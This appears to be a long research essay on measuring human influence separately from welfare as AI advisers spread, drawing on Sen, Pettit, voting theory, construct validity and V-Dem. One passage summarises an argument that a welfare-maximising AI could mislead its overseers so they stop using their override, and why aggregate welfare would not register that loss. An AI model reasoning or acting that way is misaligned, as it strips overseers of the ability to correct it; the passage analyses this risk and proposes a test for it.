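Under a stricter test, a change is acceptable only if the person would prefer it to having no AI at all, both by her old standards and by any others she might come to have. Carroll and colleagues propose a rule of this kind. Passing it would be strong evidence that a change is acceptable, but very few changes pass, and in several of their examples the AI may not act at all.

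Researchers could also ask what people would want if they knew more. This works when someone changes his mind about a medicine because he has learned of its side effects. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that this approach does not address the harder case, in which people's values would change even if they were already well informed. Two people could know everything about a forest and still disagree about what it is worth.

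A more practical version would be to tell people how someone had influenced them and then ask again. The participants who met an AI with an assigned ranking could learn that the ranking had nothing to do with them. If they went back to their first choice, they had probably trusted what seemed to be the AI's judgment. If they kept their new choice, they might have found the AI's reasons good or just grown used to the choice.

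### Judging how opinions form

Researchers could score the process behind a change in preferences instead of asking people what they think of the change. They might check whether the claims people heard were true, whether they also heard opposing views, and whether they could question the source or leave. *Who's in Charge?* already does some of this by rating Claude on whether it corrected misunderstandings and helped users work out their own values. This approach allows people to change their minds completely if the conditions were good.

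But there is no neutral standard for good conditions. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools deliberately teach tolerance and self-control, and that health campaigns deliberately turn people against smoking. Many people approve of both, though neither leaves its audience to form a view undisturbed. Anyone designing a process score would have to explain why a health campaign is acceptable and a cigarette advertisement is not, and "because smoking kills" is a judgment about the result. An adviser could also pass the test dishonestly by telling people only selected truths.

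Every preference has outside causes, so a measure can't require people to have formed their wishes without any. The council members' original wishes came from parents, teachers and newspapers. The number of independent sources may matter more for collective influence. Suppose each of the three members has her own adviser, which picks a side by its own coin toss and always persuades her. Any one adviser then changes the outcome only when the other two disagree, which is half the time. If all three members share one adviser, it settles every question. Each member's wishes depend equally on an adviser in both cases, but only in the second can a single company or fault determine how the whole council votes. Counting sources doesn't show whether any of them is honest, but it is easier than judging millions of conversations.

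### Leaving preferences out

Goal-neutral measures, such as channel capacity and individual power, don't depend on what people want, so an adviser can't raise the council's score by making its members content. For the same reason, the score doesn't fall when the adviser takes control of what the members want. At ε = 0, the members as a group still have 1 bit of power even if the adviser decides which result they will want. Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is for. It correctly shows that nothing prevents the members from achieving their goals, but showing who chose those goals requires a separate figure.

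Dahl's formula can measure influence over preferences if the action x is "the member comes to want yes". On the council whose adviser changes wishes half the time, a member ends up wanting yes with probability 0.75 if the adviser is for it and 0.25 if the adviser is against it, so M = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. This measure is also limited, because M would be just as high if the adviser had good reasons and the member had understood them.

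### Telling learning from steering

Randomly giving people advisers with opposite aims would help to separate the two. Suppose half of a town's residents favour a new pool. Researchers give some of them an adviser that argues for the pool, some an adviser that argues against it, and some no adviser. Here are two invented results:

| Support for the pool afterwards | No adviser | Adviser in favour | Adviser against |
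|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 50% | 63% | 37% |
| Second town | 50% | 66% | 60% |

In the first town, people moved towards the position their adviser argued for, and the 26-point gap measures how far the choice of adviser steered them. In the second, the gap is only 6 points, and both groups moved towards supporting the pool. This shared movement may be learning, perhaps because even the adviser who opposed the pool had to admit that a grant would pay for it. It could also be an error that both advisers picked up from similar training. A fourth group, given information prepared by people on both sides, would help to show which. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuaders argued for the assigned proposal on each issue, so their results can't be divided into steering and shared movement.

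The test works less well for questions of value, where there may be no fact for people to converge on. Two honest advisers might leave people further apart by helping them see what they cared about. For such questions, researchers could vary the quality of the advice instead of its direction. If sound arguments moved people no more than bad ones, the change would be hard to call learning. Researchers could also tell people afterwards which claims were false and see whether those who had relied on those claims changed their minds.

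Researchers can also follow people up after taking the adviser away. If their views drift back within weeks, the change probably depended on continued contact. Lasting change is harder to interpret, since people forget true facts and can keep beliefs from childhood propaganda all their lives. It would help to have people talk to an adviser on the other side before the last interview, and to ask them to explain their views without help. Hackenburg and colleagues want to know whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects they found. Many people talk to an assistant every day, so a trial would have to leave each adviser in place for months before removing it.

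## Whether influence can be measured apart from welfare

Welfare is how well people's lives go, whoever or whatever is responsible. Governments publish figures on much of it, such as incomes and life expectancy, but these figures can't show how much influence people have, because people can have a lot of influence or very little whether their lives go well or badly. For example, an adviser that changes people's wishes may leave them better off, while one that faithfully carries out their wishes may leave them worse off.

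| | People live well | People live badly |
|---|---|---|
| Much influence | Norwegians, who elect the governments that manage their oil money | The citizens of Athens in 415 BC, who voted to invade Sicily and lost almost the whole expedition |
| Little influence | The people of Brunei, whose sultan holds no national elections but spends oil money on free schools and cheap health care | Black South Africans in 1984, who had no vote for the national parliament |

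The United Nations puts both Norway and Brunei in its top group for human development, although only Norway's people choose their government. A high score therefore does not show that a country's people have that choice. Income is a poor guide even to welfare. *Freedom of Choice* (Sen, 1987) compares figures for 1984, when South Africa produced $2,340 per head and had a life expectancy of 54 years, while Sri Lanka produced $360 per head and had a life expectancy of 70.

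Influence and welfare can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the three council members always agree, but want the option that is better for them only 80% of the time. Their adviser is a guardian, which always knows the better option and recommends it regardless of what they want.

| Reliance ε | Decisions that are better for the members | Members' responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1 |
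| 0.5 | 90% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 |

Anyone who tracked only the quality of the decisions would report steady progress.

### Agency and well-being

In his 1984 lectures *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen looks at people from two points of view, well-being and agency. A person's well-being is how her own life is going. Her agency covers whatever she values and tries to bring about, which may not benefit her. A doctor who volunteers to work in an epidemic uses her agency in a way that reduces her well-being. If her government kept her at home, she would be safer but have less agency. Sen concludes that neither point of view can be reduced to the other.

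Economists often don't separate influence from welfare. In standard consumer theory, a set of options is worth as much as the best option in it, so a shopper who was going to buy bread anyway would be no worse off if the shop removed everything else. Sen replies that this treats three separate questions as one: how much freedom she has, how much that freedom adds to her well-being, and how much it should count when we judge a society. The shopper may be no worse off, but she has less freedom than before.

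In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen illustrates the point with a woman called Natasha, who wants to go out one evening. If the self-appointed guardians of her society order her to stay in, they obviously violate her freedom. Sen says they also violate it if they order her to go out, even though she would have chosen to, because being forced to go out differs from choosing to. Her evening might be just as pleasant, and a measure of congruence between her preferences and the outcome would record a perfect match.

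Asking people how satisfied they are doesn't reliably show how much influence they have. Sen describes a disabled man who has come to terms with his condition and takes pleasure in small things. His contentment may be real, but a score based on it would not show that he can't move about freely. People who have grown used to having no say in how their country is run could also be content.

### Letting others carry out one's wishes

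Sen doesn't think freedom requires people to make every choice themselves. *Capability and Freedom* (Pettit, 2001) discusses Sen's example of an unconscious patient who had wanted to avoid a certain treatment. The doctors respect her wish, although they think the treatment would improve her chances of recovery. She makes no choice and may well end up worse off, but Sen says her liberty is well served because what happens depends on what she would have chosen.

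If this is right, people can have influence through an AI system that carries out their wishes. Pettit accepts Sen's idea, but says that someone's preference has to be satisfied because it is her preference, and that two further conditions have to hold.

The first condition for freedom is that a person would get what she wanted, whatever that was. Otherwise, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Pettit adds a second condition to Sen's account, which is that the result must not depend on the favour of someone who could withdraw it, so the slaves of a kindly master are not free.

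The second condition, which applies Pettit's idea of non-domination, still lets people leave a great deal to others. One person may act on another's past instructions, or guess what she wants, knowing she will dismiss him if he guesses wrong. Under what Pettit calls virtual control, she may even pay no attention to an arrangement for years, provided she would notice and change it if it stopped giving her what she wanted.

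On the council at ε = 1, an adviser that always recommends yes fails the first condition even if the members always want yes. A faithful adviser passes it, but passes the second only if the members would notice and replace it if it stopped being faithful. In that case they have virtual control. If they would not notice, or their supplier would refuse to replace it, they get what they want only as long as the adviser stays faithful. The minutes would be the same in both cases, so a researcher would have to look at the contract and test whether the members could spot a bad recommendation.

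In *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, Qizilbash argues that Sen's and Pettit's ideas of freedom are distinct but more closely connected than their exchange suggests. The two ideas still lead to different measurements, because Pettit's, unlike Sen's, excludes what people can attain only through someone's favour.

### Success, luck and decisiveness

Voting theory offers a way to quantify part of this distinction. In 1980, the political philosopher Brian Barry divided a person's success, which is how often she gets the outcome she wants, into decisiveness and luck. She is lucky when she would have got the outcome she wanted anyway.

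Laruelle and Valenciano (2005) show in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations* that calculating either success or decisiveness requires the voting rule and the probability of each pattern of votes. On the council without an adviser, if each member is equally likely to want yes or no, a member's success of 0.75 is the sum of 0.5 decisiveness and 0.25 luck. The luck comes from votes in which all three members agree, so she would have won without voting.

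The split changes when the members' wishes change, even if the rule stays the same.

| How often each member wants yes | Success | Decisiveness | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Always | 1 | 0 | 1 |

As the members agree more often, each gets her way more often but decides the outcome less often. If they all always want yes, each always succeeds and is never decisive.

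If this last council has an adviser that always says yes, and the members rely on it completely (ε = 1), each member's success is still 1 and her decisiveness is still 0. Individual scores therefore can't show whether the members together determine the outcome. The difference appears only when the three are scored as a group. If they had all wanted no, the council without an adviser would have voted no, but the council with one would still have voted yes. As a group, the first council therefore has a decisiveness of 1 and no luck, while the second has a decisiveness of 0 and owes all its success to luck. At ε = 0.5, the group's success would be half decisiveness and half luck.

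A researcher could measure the members' success from the minutes and a survey. Their decisiveness as a group is harder to measure, because if the members always want a yes, the minutes can't show what would happen if they wanted a no. Someone would have to create such a case, perhaps with practice questions to which the members strongly prefer the answer no.

*Success versus decisiveness*, a 2004 case study of three proposed voting rules for the European Union's Council of Ministers, argues that success matters when judging whether a voting rule is good. A citizen choosing between two constitutions might sensibly prefer the one that usually gave her what she wanted, even if her own vote decided the outcome less often. But her success rate would be a poor measure of her influence, because it includes the times she got what she wanted by luck.

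### What a welfare goal leaves unprotected

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an AI system in charge could have a reason to neutralise human oversight even if it really cared about people's welfare. Leaving influence out of the accounts could therefore do harm even under such a system.

Suppose an AI system's goal is the total welfare of humanity. Killing or impoverishing people would defeat that goal. But a few people, such as laboratory staff and regulators, can override the system, and they may do so for reasons that have little to do with anyone's welfare, such as legal liability or political pressure. The system therefore expects to achieve more if they use the override less often. It could bring this about by misleading them, which Clark calls capture, so that they still have the override but don't use it when it matters.

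Capturing the overseers counts against the goal only to the extent that it harms them. Clark assumes that a person can't lose more than her entire welfare by being captured, and that there are about 20,000 overseers in a world of 8.1 billion people, so the loss is at most about 2.5 millionths of the total. If capture would achieve a thousandth more of the goal, about eight million people, 400 times as many, would have to hold the override before the loss could outweigh the gain. In a town of 10,000 people, 200 of them overseers, the loss could be as much as 2%, so the goal itself would do more to protect them.

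The figure of 20,000 is an assumption, and the comparison treats the most the system could achieve as equal to humanity's entire welfare. A system with a more modest task might gain too little from capture to justify it. Capture might also fail or provoke the intervention it was meant to avoid.

According to Clark, other conditions matter more. One is that the system must expect to learn nothing from being overruled, because a system that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes has a good reason to keep them well informed. The result also depends on what welfare includes. If welfare is only pleasure, misleading the overseers doesn't reduce it as long as they feel fine. If welfare includes everyone's control over their surroundings, as it does on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of capabilities, capture harms all 8.1 billion people, and the system no longer benefits from having few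 overseers. A goal that forbade capture outright would also prevent it.

If statisticians averaged everyone's welfare and counted only the overseers' own loss, the capture of every overseer in the world would lower the average by a few millionths. No survey could detect that change, even though people would have lost their ability to stop the system.

Counting how often overseers intervene would not reveal it either, since a low rate could come from well-founded trust or from capture. Clark's test is to ask whether overseers would still hold back if they had accurate information. A researcher could apply it by giving some overseers an independent account of what the system had done and others only the system's own reports, then comparing how often each group intervened. The test works only while people can still understand the independent account.

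*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also separates influence from other conditions. It describes the state of humanity with three descriptors (biological survival, civilizational capacity and meaningful agency), which need not be measured on the same scale. A large, healthy population could have permanently lost its agency, while the survivors of a catastrophe might still be able to rebuild and decide their own future.

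### How far the separation can go

The same paper concedes that deciding which forms of influence matter, and whose interests they represent, involves normative judgments. Sen similarly argues that adding up capabilities requires weights, and that choosing the weights is "inescapably evaluational". Giving every option equal weight is also an evaluative choice.

Men's life expectancy in England and Wales rose by 6.6 years between 1911 and 1921 and by 6.5 years between 1941 and 1951, but by no more than 4.1 years in any other decade from 1901 to 1960. Sen attributes the two jumps largely to the planned distribution of food and medical care during the world wars. He counts a longer life as a gain in freedom, because nearly everyone who can live longer chooses to. But rationing also limited what people could buy, so whether they became freer overall depends on how one weighs extra years of life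 against a choice of groceries. A measure of freedom that gave most of the weight to the extra years would be very close to a measure of welfare.

Another objection is that outcomes are often the only observable evidence of influence. When Brazil's voting machines gave less educated people an effective vote, the evidence of their influence was that health spending rose and their babies were healthier.

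These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could choose a measure of influence without a view of what is good for people, but they don't show that the resulting score has to rise and fall with welfare. A researcher might study influence over hospitals because health matters, then measure whether hospitals do what patients want without checking whether they recover. If Brazil's new voters had wanted football stadiums and got them, that would have been equally good evidence of their influence, whatever it did for their health.

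### The aristocrats who lived well

A different challenge is that a loss of influence may not matter much. One reply to Kulveit and colleagues compares humanity to the aristocracies that lost power during the Industrial Revolution. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse, because the economy was growing, and most other people gained. People might likewise own land and shares, trade with AI systems and live comfortably under the protection of the law. Retired people already live on their savings, and any one person is far weaker than everyone else combined, yet most people don't live in fear of the rest. The reply adds that AI systems may deserve moral consideration, in which case human power would not be the only thing at stake.

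Others answered that people might have nothing to offer in trade once machines could do everything better. If AI systems also earned higher returns on their investments, they could end up owning nearly everything. It is also unclear what would make a far more capable party obey the law, just as chimpanzees could not have kept humans out of their forests by passing a law.

The history of aristocracies supports both sides. Many English landowners stayed rich after losing much of their political power, while Russian nobles lost their estates after 1917, and some lost their lives. But the English landowners still had the protection of the courts and a voice in Parliament, so they had lost only some of their influence. Their case is better evidence that relative disempowerment can be comfortable than that people can safely lose all their influence.

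The comparison with aristocrats also depends on the distinction between influence and welfare, which it is meant to make unimportant. To say that aristocrats lost power without living worse, a historian has to measure their power and their living standards separately. If the critic is right, humanity's influence would fall while its welfare held steady for generations, whereas if Kulveit and colleagues are right, welfare would eventually follow influence down. A combined index could not show which was happening.

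### Data that could separate the two

The most useful cases are those where people want something other than what benefits them. In 2012, the city council of Portland, Oregon, decided to add fluoride to the water, which dental associations recommend because it protects teeth. Opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum, and in 2013 voters rejected the plan. The decision may have been worse for their teeth, but it followed their wishes, so a measure of influence should count it as evidence of their influence.

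Cases where residents' wishes and interests differ are easy to miss in a large collection of decisions. Suppose the two coincide on 160 questions out of 200. A government that always served residents' interests and never considered their wishes would still match those wishes 80% of the time, which is another kind of coincidental representation. Only the other 40 questions could show whether a government responds to wishes or to interests, and identifying them requires a judgment about what benefits people. Researchers could reduce disagreement about that judgment by using questions where the benefit is fairly clear, such as whether to adopt a policy that would prevent deaths.

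Experiments can show how much people care about deciding for themselves. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), the economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz let participants choose a project or hand the choice to a partner. Each participant stated the minimum effort she would require from the partner before handing over the choice. At that minimum, keeping the choice and handing it over should be equally attractive to her. The economists then offered her the gambles that resulted from each option, without any choice of project, and measured how much guaranteed money she considered each gamble worth.

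Suppose a participant valued the gamble from handing over the choice at 58 and the gamble from keeping it at 50 (these numbers are invented). She had treated the two as equal when the second came with the right to decide, so that right was worth 8 to her, apart from anything it might earn. Most participants placed a positive value on the right.

This seems to show that influence is part of what makes people's lives go well, so a welfare figure based only on income would miss some of what they lose when someone else decides for them. But the 8 measures how much she values deciding, and someone might pay as much to choose between two projects that hardly differ. The experiment also involved a choice that one person could make alone. People might pay much less for one vote among a million, or much more to keep humans in charge of a decision.

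Finally, an indicator of influence should not rise merely because people get richer. In *Agency for Sustainable Development*, a report for the United Nations Development Programme, Patil and Rovenskaya (2024) reviewed existing indices and found that many meant to capture people's agency measure outcomes instead. Their own tentative proposals have the same problem. They suggest measuring "economic agency", the pursuit of material wants, by GDP for a society and net income for a person, though they call GDP a very rough proxy. A country's economic agency would then rise with its income by definition.

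Patil and Rovenskaya also propose a rough proxy for "sustainable agency", people's ability to benefit others, including future generations. It is 1 divided by the product of GDP and the carbon emitted per unit of GDP. That product equals total emissions, so a country's score would double if a war or a depression halved its emissions, even though its people had not chosen to cut them. They warn against combining the different types of agency into one number. Some of the other indicators they suggest, such as how much citizens take part in political decisions, are closer to influence.

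A sudden windfall would be a good test of whether an index measures influence apart from welfare. If the price of oil doubled and Brunei's sultan spent the extra revenue on better clinics, his subjects' welfare would probably rise, but an index of their influence over the government should stay the same. If he gave them cash instead, they would gain some influence over their own lives, because they could decide how to spend it, and an index of that influence should rise. The index of their influence over the government should still stay the same unless he also began to do what they wanted.

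## How one would know that a measure measures influence

An index of people's influence over Brunei's government should not change when the oil price doubles. An index that never changes would also pass this test, so passing one test is weak evidence that an index measures influence. Nor can a score be checked directly, because nobody has a correct figure for human influence.

Psychologists had the same problem with traits such as anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that researchers without a trustworthy standard to check a test against should write down what their theory predicts about the scores, then test those predictions. For instance, a test of proneness to anxiety should give high scores to students whose friends call them tense and whose palms sweat when they fail an exam. If the scores also correlated with social class and career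 plans, the test might be measuring academic ambition instead.

Cronbach and Meehl compare this with the history of the thermometer. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt. Later they trusted thermometers more than their own skin, because a given material melted at almost the same reading every time and physicists could explain why mercury expands. A measure of influence could first be tested on cases where nearly everyone agrees. If it did well, people could eventually use it to correct their impressions of cases where they disagree.

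In *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), Jacobs and Wallach apply these ideas to software that scores people and stress that validity is always a matter of degree. Several kinds of evidence can raise or lower confidence in a score.

### Covering the concept

A measure can leave out part of its concept or include something outside it. Jacobs and Wallach describe software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. It predicts how much each patient will cost, on the assumption that the sickest patients cost the most. But Black patients had less access to care, so less had been spent on them than on equally sick white patients. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black.

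Counting appeals against welfare decisions would be a similar mistake. Claimants with no practical way to appeal would make few appeals, and a researcher might conclude that they were content.

One way to check coverage is to list the ways people could lose influence and see which would change the score. The council's members could lose their votes, lose control of the agenda, come to rely on the adviser, or have the adviser reshape what they want. Coalition counts based only on the rules would miss members' growing reliance on the adviser, for example, and all four families would miss a change in what members want.

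### Agreement between methods

If two methods measure the same thing, their results should agree, but agreement is good evidence only if the methods are independent. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend and counts any new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with those of other programs based on arrests, but all of them would miss crimes that never led to an arrest. Similarly, two indices of voting power could agree perfectly about the council at ε = 1 because both use only the rules.

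*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposes measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods. The table applies this idea to 100 imaginary towns and gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

| | Influence, from a survey | Satisfaction, from a survey | Influence, from a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
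| Satisfaction, from a survey | 0.70 | | |
| Influence, from a trial | 0.25 | 0.20 | |
| Satisfaction, from how few people move away | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The survey asks residents whether they have a say and whether they like where they live. In the trial, researchers show councillors a poll of residents' views and record how often the councillors change a decision.

The two measures of influence correlate at only 0.25. This is lower than the correlation between influence and satisfaction in the same survey (0.70), and even lower than the one between survey influence and the number of people moving away (0.35), which share neither a trait nor a method. The survey question about having a say therefore seems to measure mostly how contented people are. Without the other two correlations, the 0.25 might have seemed modest but encouraging.

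In real data, two measures of the same trait can correlate less than measures of two different traits. In one study that Campbell and Fiske re-examined, classmates' ratings of children's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but ratings of courtesy and a word-association test of courtesy correlated at 0.13.

A high correlation with a measure of something else can also count against a measure. In a study from 1936, the memory, comprehension and vocabulary parts of a "social intelligence" test correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31. Each part correlated at least as well, at 0.31 to 0.48, with the matching part of an ordinary test of mental ability. The social intelligence test therefore gave no good evidence of a separate ability. Likewise, an influence index that correlated this closely with income would give no good evidence that it measured anything separate from income.

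### The same faults in tests of AI

Researchers have applied these checks to benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. In one analysis, using benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

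They also found that a widely reported measure of bias, the accuracy score on a benchmark called BBQ, ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks do. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

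Measures of human influence could easily have this problem, because AI models already produce some of the ratings. If one model rated hospitals for both patients' influence and quality of care, the two sets of ratings might agree only because the same model produced them. Moon and Boudreaux want researchers to design benchmarks that show when AI systems reduce the number of humans in decisive coalitions or shape the options that reach them. Researchers would need to compare those benchmarks with evidence from a different method.

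Low agreement doesn't always mean that a measure is bad. Two instruments may disagree because they use different versions of a concept, as Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper arguing that AI evaluation should borrow from social science. The guarantee and responsiveness *should* disagree about a council with a faithful adviser. It makes more sense to look for agreement within one family of measures, for example by estimating reliance once from practice questions and once by switching the adviser off for a month. Between families, researchers can check whether the measures diverge where theory predicts they will.

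### Scores that stay still and scores that move

A score should not jump when what it measures has not changed. In a case Jacobs and Wallach report, Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher, scored 6 out of 100 on a computer model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next, though his teaching could hardly have improved that much.

A steady score isn't enough either, since it might stay the same when influence changes. Cronbach and Meehl therefore prefer to intervene and test again. In their discussion of coaching for intelligence tests, the test may well measure something real if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, but if only the score improves, the pupil has just learned to take tests.

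Suppose a town starts holding monthly public meetings and its influence score rises. Researchers could check whether the town's decisions now depend more on what residents want. If they don't, the score is measuring meetings rather than influence. If governments care about the score, some will try to raise it without giving residents more influence, so researchers would have to repeat the check.

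### How V-Dem uses disagreement among experts

Political scientists already publish yearly scores for things nobody can observe directly, such as how free a country's press is. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project at the University of Gothenburg draws on over 4,200 country experts (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026). Around five experts independently rate each question for each country and year. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* allows for both differences of opinion and mistakes, instead of simply averaging the ratings.

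Suppose one expert rates a country's press freedom 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and another rates it 3. They may disagree about the country, or the second may rate more generously. If both also rate a written description of an imaginary country, and the second again gives it one point more, generosity is the more likely explanation. V-Dem uses a statistical model in which each country has a true level that can't be observed directly. The model estimates that level together with how generously and how reliably each expert rates, and gives less weight to experts whose ratings fit poorly with everyone else's.

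V-Dem publishes a range around each estimate. Its *Methodology* states that if the ranges for two estimates don't overlap, V-Dem is confident that the difference isn't a result of measurement error. If a country's score fell from 0.60 (range 0.54 to 0.66) to 0.50 (range 0.45 to 0.55), the ranges would overlap slightly, so a newspaper should not report the change as a proven decline.

This is a good model for scoring human influence because it uses disagreement to judge how far to trust a score. Few tests of AI assess how far their scores can be trusted. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

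But the method cannot detect a mistake that all the experts make, because the model treats their agreement as a sign of reliability.

### Whether democracy has really declined

V-Dem's scores show democracy declining around the world over the past decade or so. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng asked whether part of this decline might come from changes in how experts score countries. They looked at indicators that need less judgment, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline. Experts who kept reading about threats to democracy may have become gloomier and marked countries down. Little and Meng accepted that leaders might instead have turned to subtler methods that only expert judgment can detect, but they thought the existing evidence didn't establish this.

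Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues replied for V-Dem in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They argued that the supposedly objective indicators cover too little of what democracy means and also depend on judgment. They also argued that the case for growing bias among experts was weak.

Those who rely on election figures and those who rely on expert ratings have each found a real weakness in the other's method. A president who buys up the newspapers but keeps holding elections may not change the election figures for years. Experts can see what he is doing, but the same alarming articles could sway all their ratings. It would help to have experts rate the same descriptions of imaginary countries every year. If those ratings fell, the experts' standards must have changed, because the descriptions had not. As another check, new experts could rate the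 1990s without seeing the old scores.

A gradual loss of human influence would probably cause the same argument, because elections would continue and the countable indicators would look normal while some experts became alarmed. To settle it, researchers would need ratings of fixed cases that were made before the alarm began.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

The proposal closest to a V-Dem for AI is *The AI Power Disparity Index*, which Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues presented at a 2025 conference on AI ethics. It would track power among four groups: academia, civil society (including the public), the technology sector and government. Each group can have power over each of the others, so the index would score 12 relationships.

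For each of the 12 relationships, Kim and colleagues want to record six entries: Dahl's bases, means, scope and amount of power (they call the amount the degree), and the cost to each side, which Harsanyi added. That makes at least 72 entries, and dividing the technology sector into large firms and start-ups would add more.

The index is still a plan. The paper concentrates on the theoretical framework, the first of ten steps in a handbook on building indexes from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It gives example indicators but no data, weights or scores. Kim and colleagues suggest settling the details by the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of everyone's views between rounds. Anonymity matters because a charity's representative might otherwise hesitate to contradict a large company.

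This design avoids several old mistakes in tracking power among people. It keeps resources separate from their effects, and it doesn't require different kinds of power to share a unit.

The index is less suited to measuring collective human influence because it defines power as a relation in which one human's wishes affect what another human does. If the council relied completely on an indifferent adviser, the members' wishes would no longer matter, but nobody else's would have replaced them. The index would show no one gaining power over the members. To record what they had lost, it would need an entry for influence that no human has.

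### How an average can hide a collapse

Kim and colleagues leave open how to combine the parts of their index. The choice matters for measuring human influence because people might lose influence in one area of life and not in others. Here are invented scores, from 0 to 1, for people's influence in each area in one country over three years.

| Year | Economy | Culture | Politics | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
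|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

In the second year, people have lost nearly all their influence over politics, yet the ordinary average has risen. An ordinary average lets gains in one area offset losses in another, and here the gains in shopping and music outweigh the loss of elections. The average falls only if politics gets more than about 35% of the total weight.

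The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, which makes a very low score hard to offset. The United Nations switched its Human Development Index to a geometric mean in 2010 largely for this reason. But the method needs scores with a true zero and no negative values. Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power can be negative, so researchers would have to convert its scores first, and the result would depend on the conversion.

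The minimum makes the collapse obvious, but it can't distinguish the second year from the third, when people lost most of their influence over the economy and culture too. It also tends to be too low when the scores contain errors. If the true score in all three areas is 0.6 and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest of the three will average about 0.52.

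Publishing the three scores side by side avoids the choice. If a government insists on one number, the lowest score should appear next to it.

### Trying the measures on history

Cronbach and Meehl recommend comparing groups that ought to differ. For example, the validity of Thurstone and Chave's scale of attitudes to the church would have been seriously doubtful if church members and non-churchgoers had got similar scores. Scores shouldn't match churchgoing perfectly, though, because some people go to church reluctantly. Likewise, an influence index that exactly matched whether a country held elections would be measuring elections rather than influence.

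The obvious cases for human influence are historical events that plainly gave people influence or took it away. The table gives one possible set of predictions.

| Event | Votes and coalitions | Responsiveness | Capability | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women in New Zealand win the vote, 1893 | Women join decisive coalitions; each man's vote matters less often | Policy depends more on women's wishes | Women can attain more political goals | Women can secure more against men's opposition |
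| The armed forces overthrow Chile's elected government, 1973 | Four commanders replace the electorate | Falls steeply | Falls for political goals | Falls steeply |
| Japan annexes Korea, 1910 | Japanese officials replace Korean ones | Falls for Korea's rulers, less for other Koreans, who had little say before | Falls for national goals | Koreans can no longer refuse Japan's demands |
| Oil money replaces merchants' payments in Kuwait, after 1946 | No change from the oil itself | Falls gradually for merchants' wishes | May rise as merchants get richer | Falls, because merchants can't withhold money the ruler no longer needs |

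These predictions depend on whom the researcher scores. If all New Zealanders had wanted the same thing in 1892, the men could have voted for it, so a measure of what a united population can achieve would not show the effect of women's suffrage. To detect that effect, the researcher has to score women separately. Studies of suffrage have already tested the prediction about responsiveness in a few places.

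Chile is a good test case for a capability measure. Its military government cut import tariffs, which gave shoppers more choice, so a measure that weighted every goal equally could show Chileans gaining influence under a dictatorship. That result should make the measure's designers reconsider the list of goals. Elections returned at the end of 1989, but the constitution kept unelected senators until 2005. Responsiveness should therefore have recovered sooner than voters' ability to guarantee outcomes.

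The Kuwaiti case most resembles what Kulveit and colleagues expect from AI. In *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990), Jill Crystal describes how the ruler had depended on the merchants for money, and how they gave up much of their political role once he had oil, although many became wealthy. A count of coalitions would miss this loss of influence unless it included what people could withhold. Researchers still dispute whether oil generally makes governments less democratic, so Kuwait's merchants are a reasonable known case, but oil-rich states as a group are not.

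The list should also include events that should not change a score. The influenza epidemic of 1918 cut American life expectancy by more than ten years but did not change who could vote or what Congress was accountable for. If an index of political influence fell sharply that year, it would be measuring health instead.

A measure's designers should not choose all the cases used to test it, because they can easily adjust its weights until it gives the expected results for familiar examples. Another team could pick half the cases and keep them secret until the designers have published their formula and predictions.

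Nobody seems to have calculated all four kinds of measure for a single set of historical cases like this. Researchers often neglect such checks. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Bean and colleagues found that only 53% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

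### When AI changes what an indicator means

A measure that passed every historical test might still fail once AI systems did much of the work. In all four events in the table, influence moved between groups of people. A measure could get those events right by detecting which group had gained influence, but miss a case in which no group of people had gained any.

An indicator can also stop tracking influence while its value stays the same. A union's membership used to be a fair sign of how much its members could stop by striking. If a port automates its cranes but keeps its dockers on to supervise them, membership doesn't change, but a strike may no longer stop any ships. Similarly, ten thousand differently worded letters to a minister used to show that thousands of people cared enough to write, but one person with a language model can now produce them in an afternoon.

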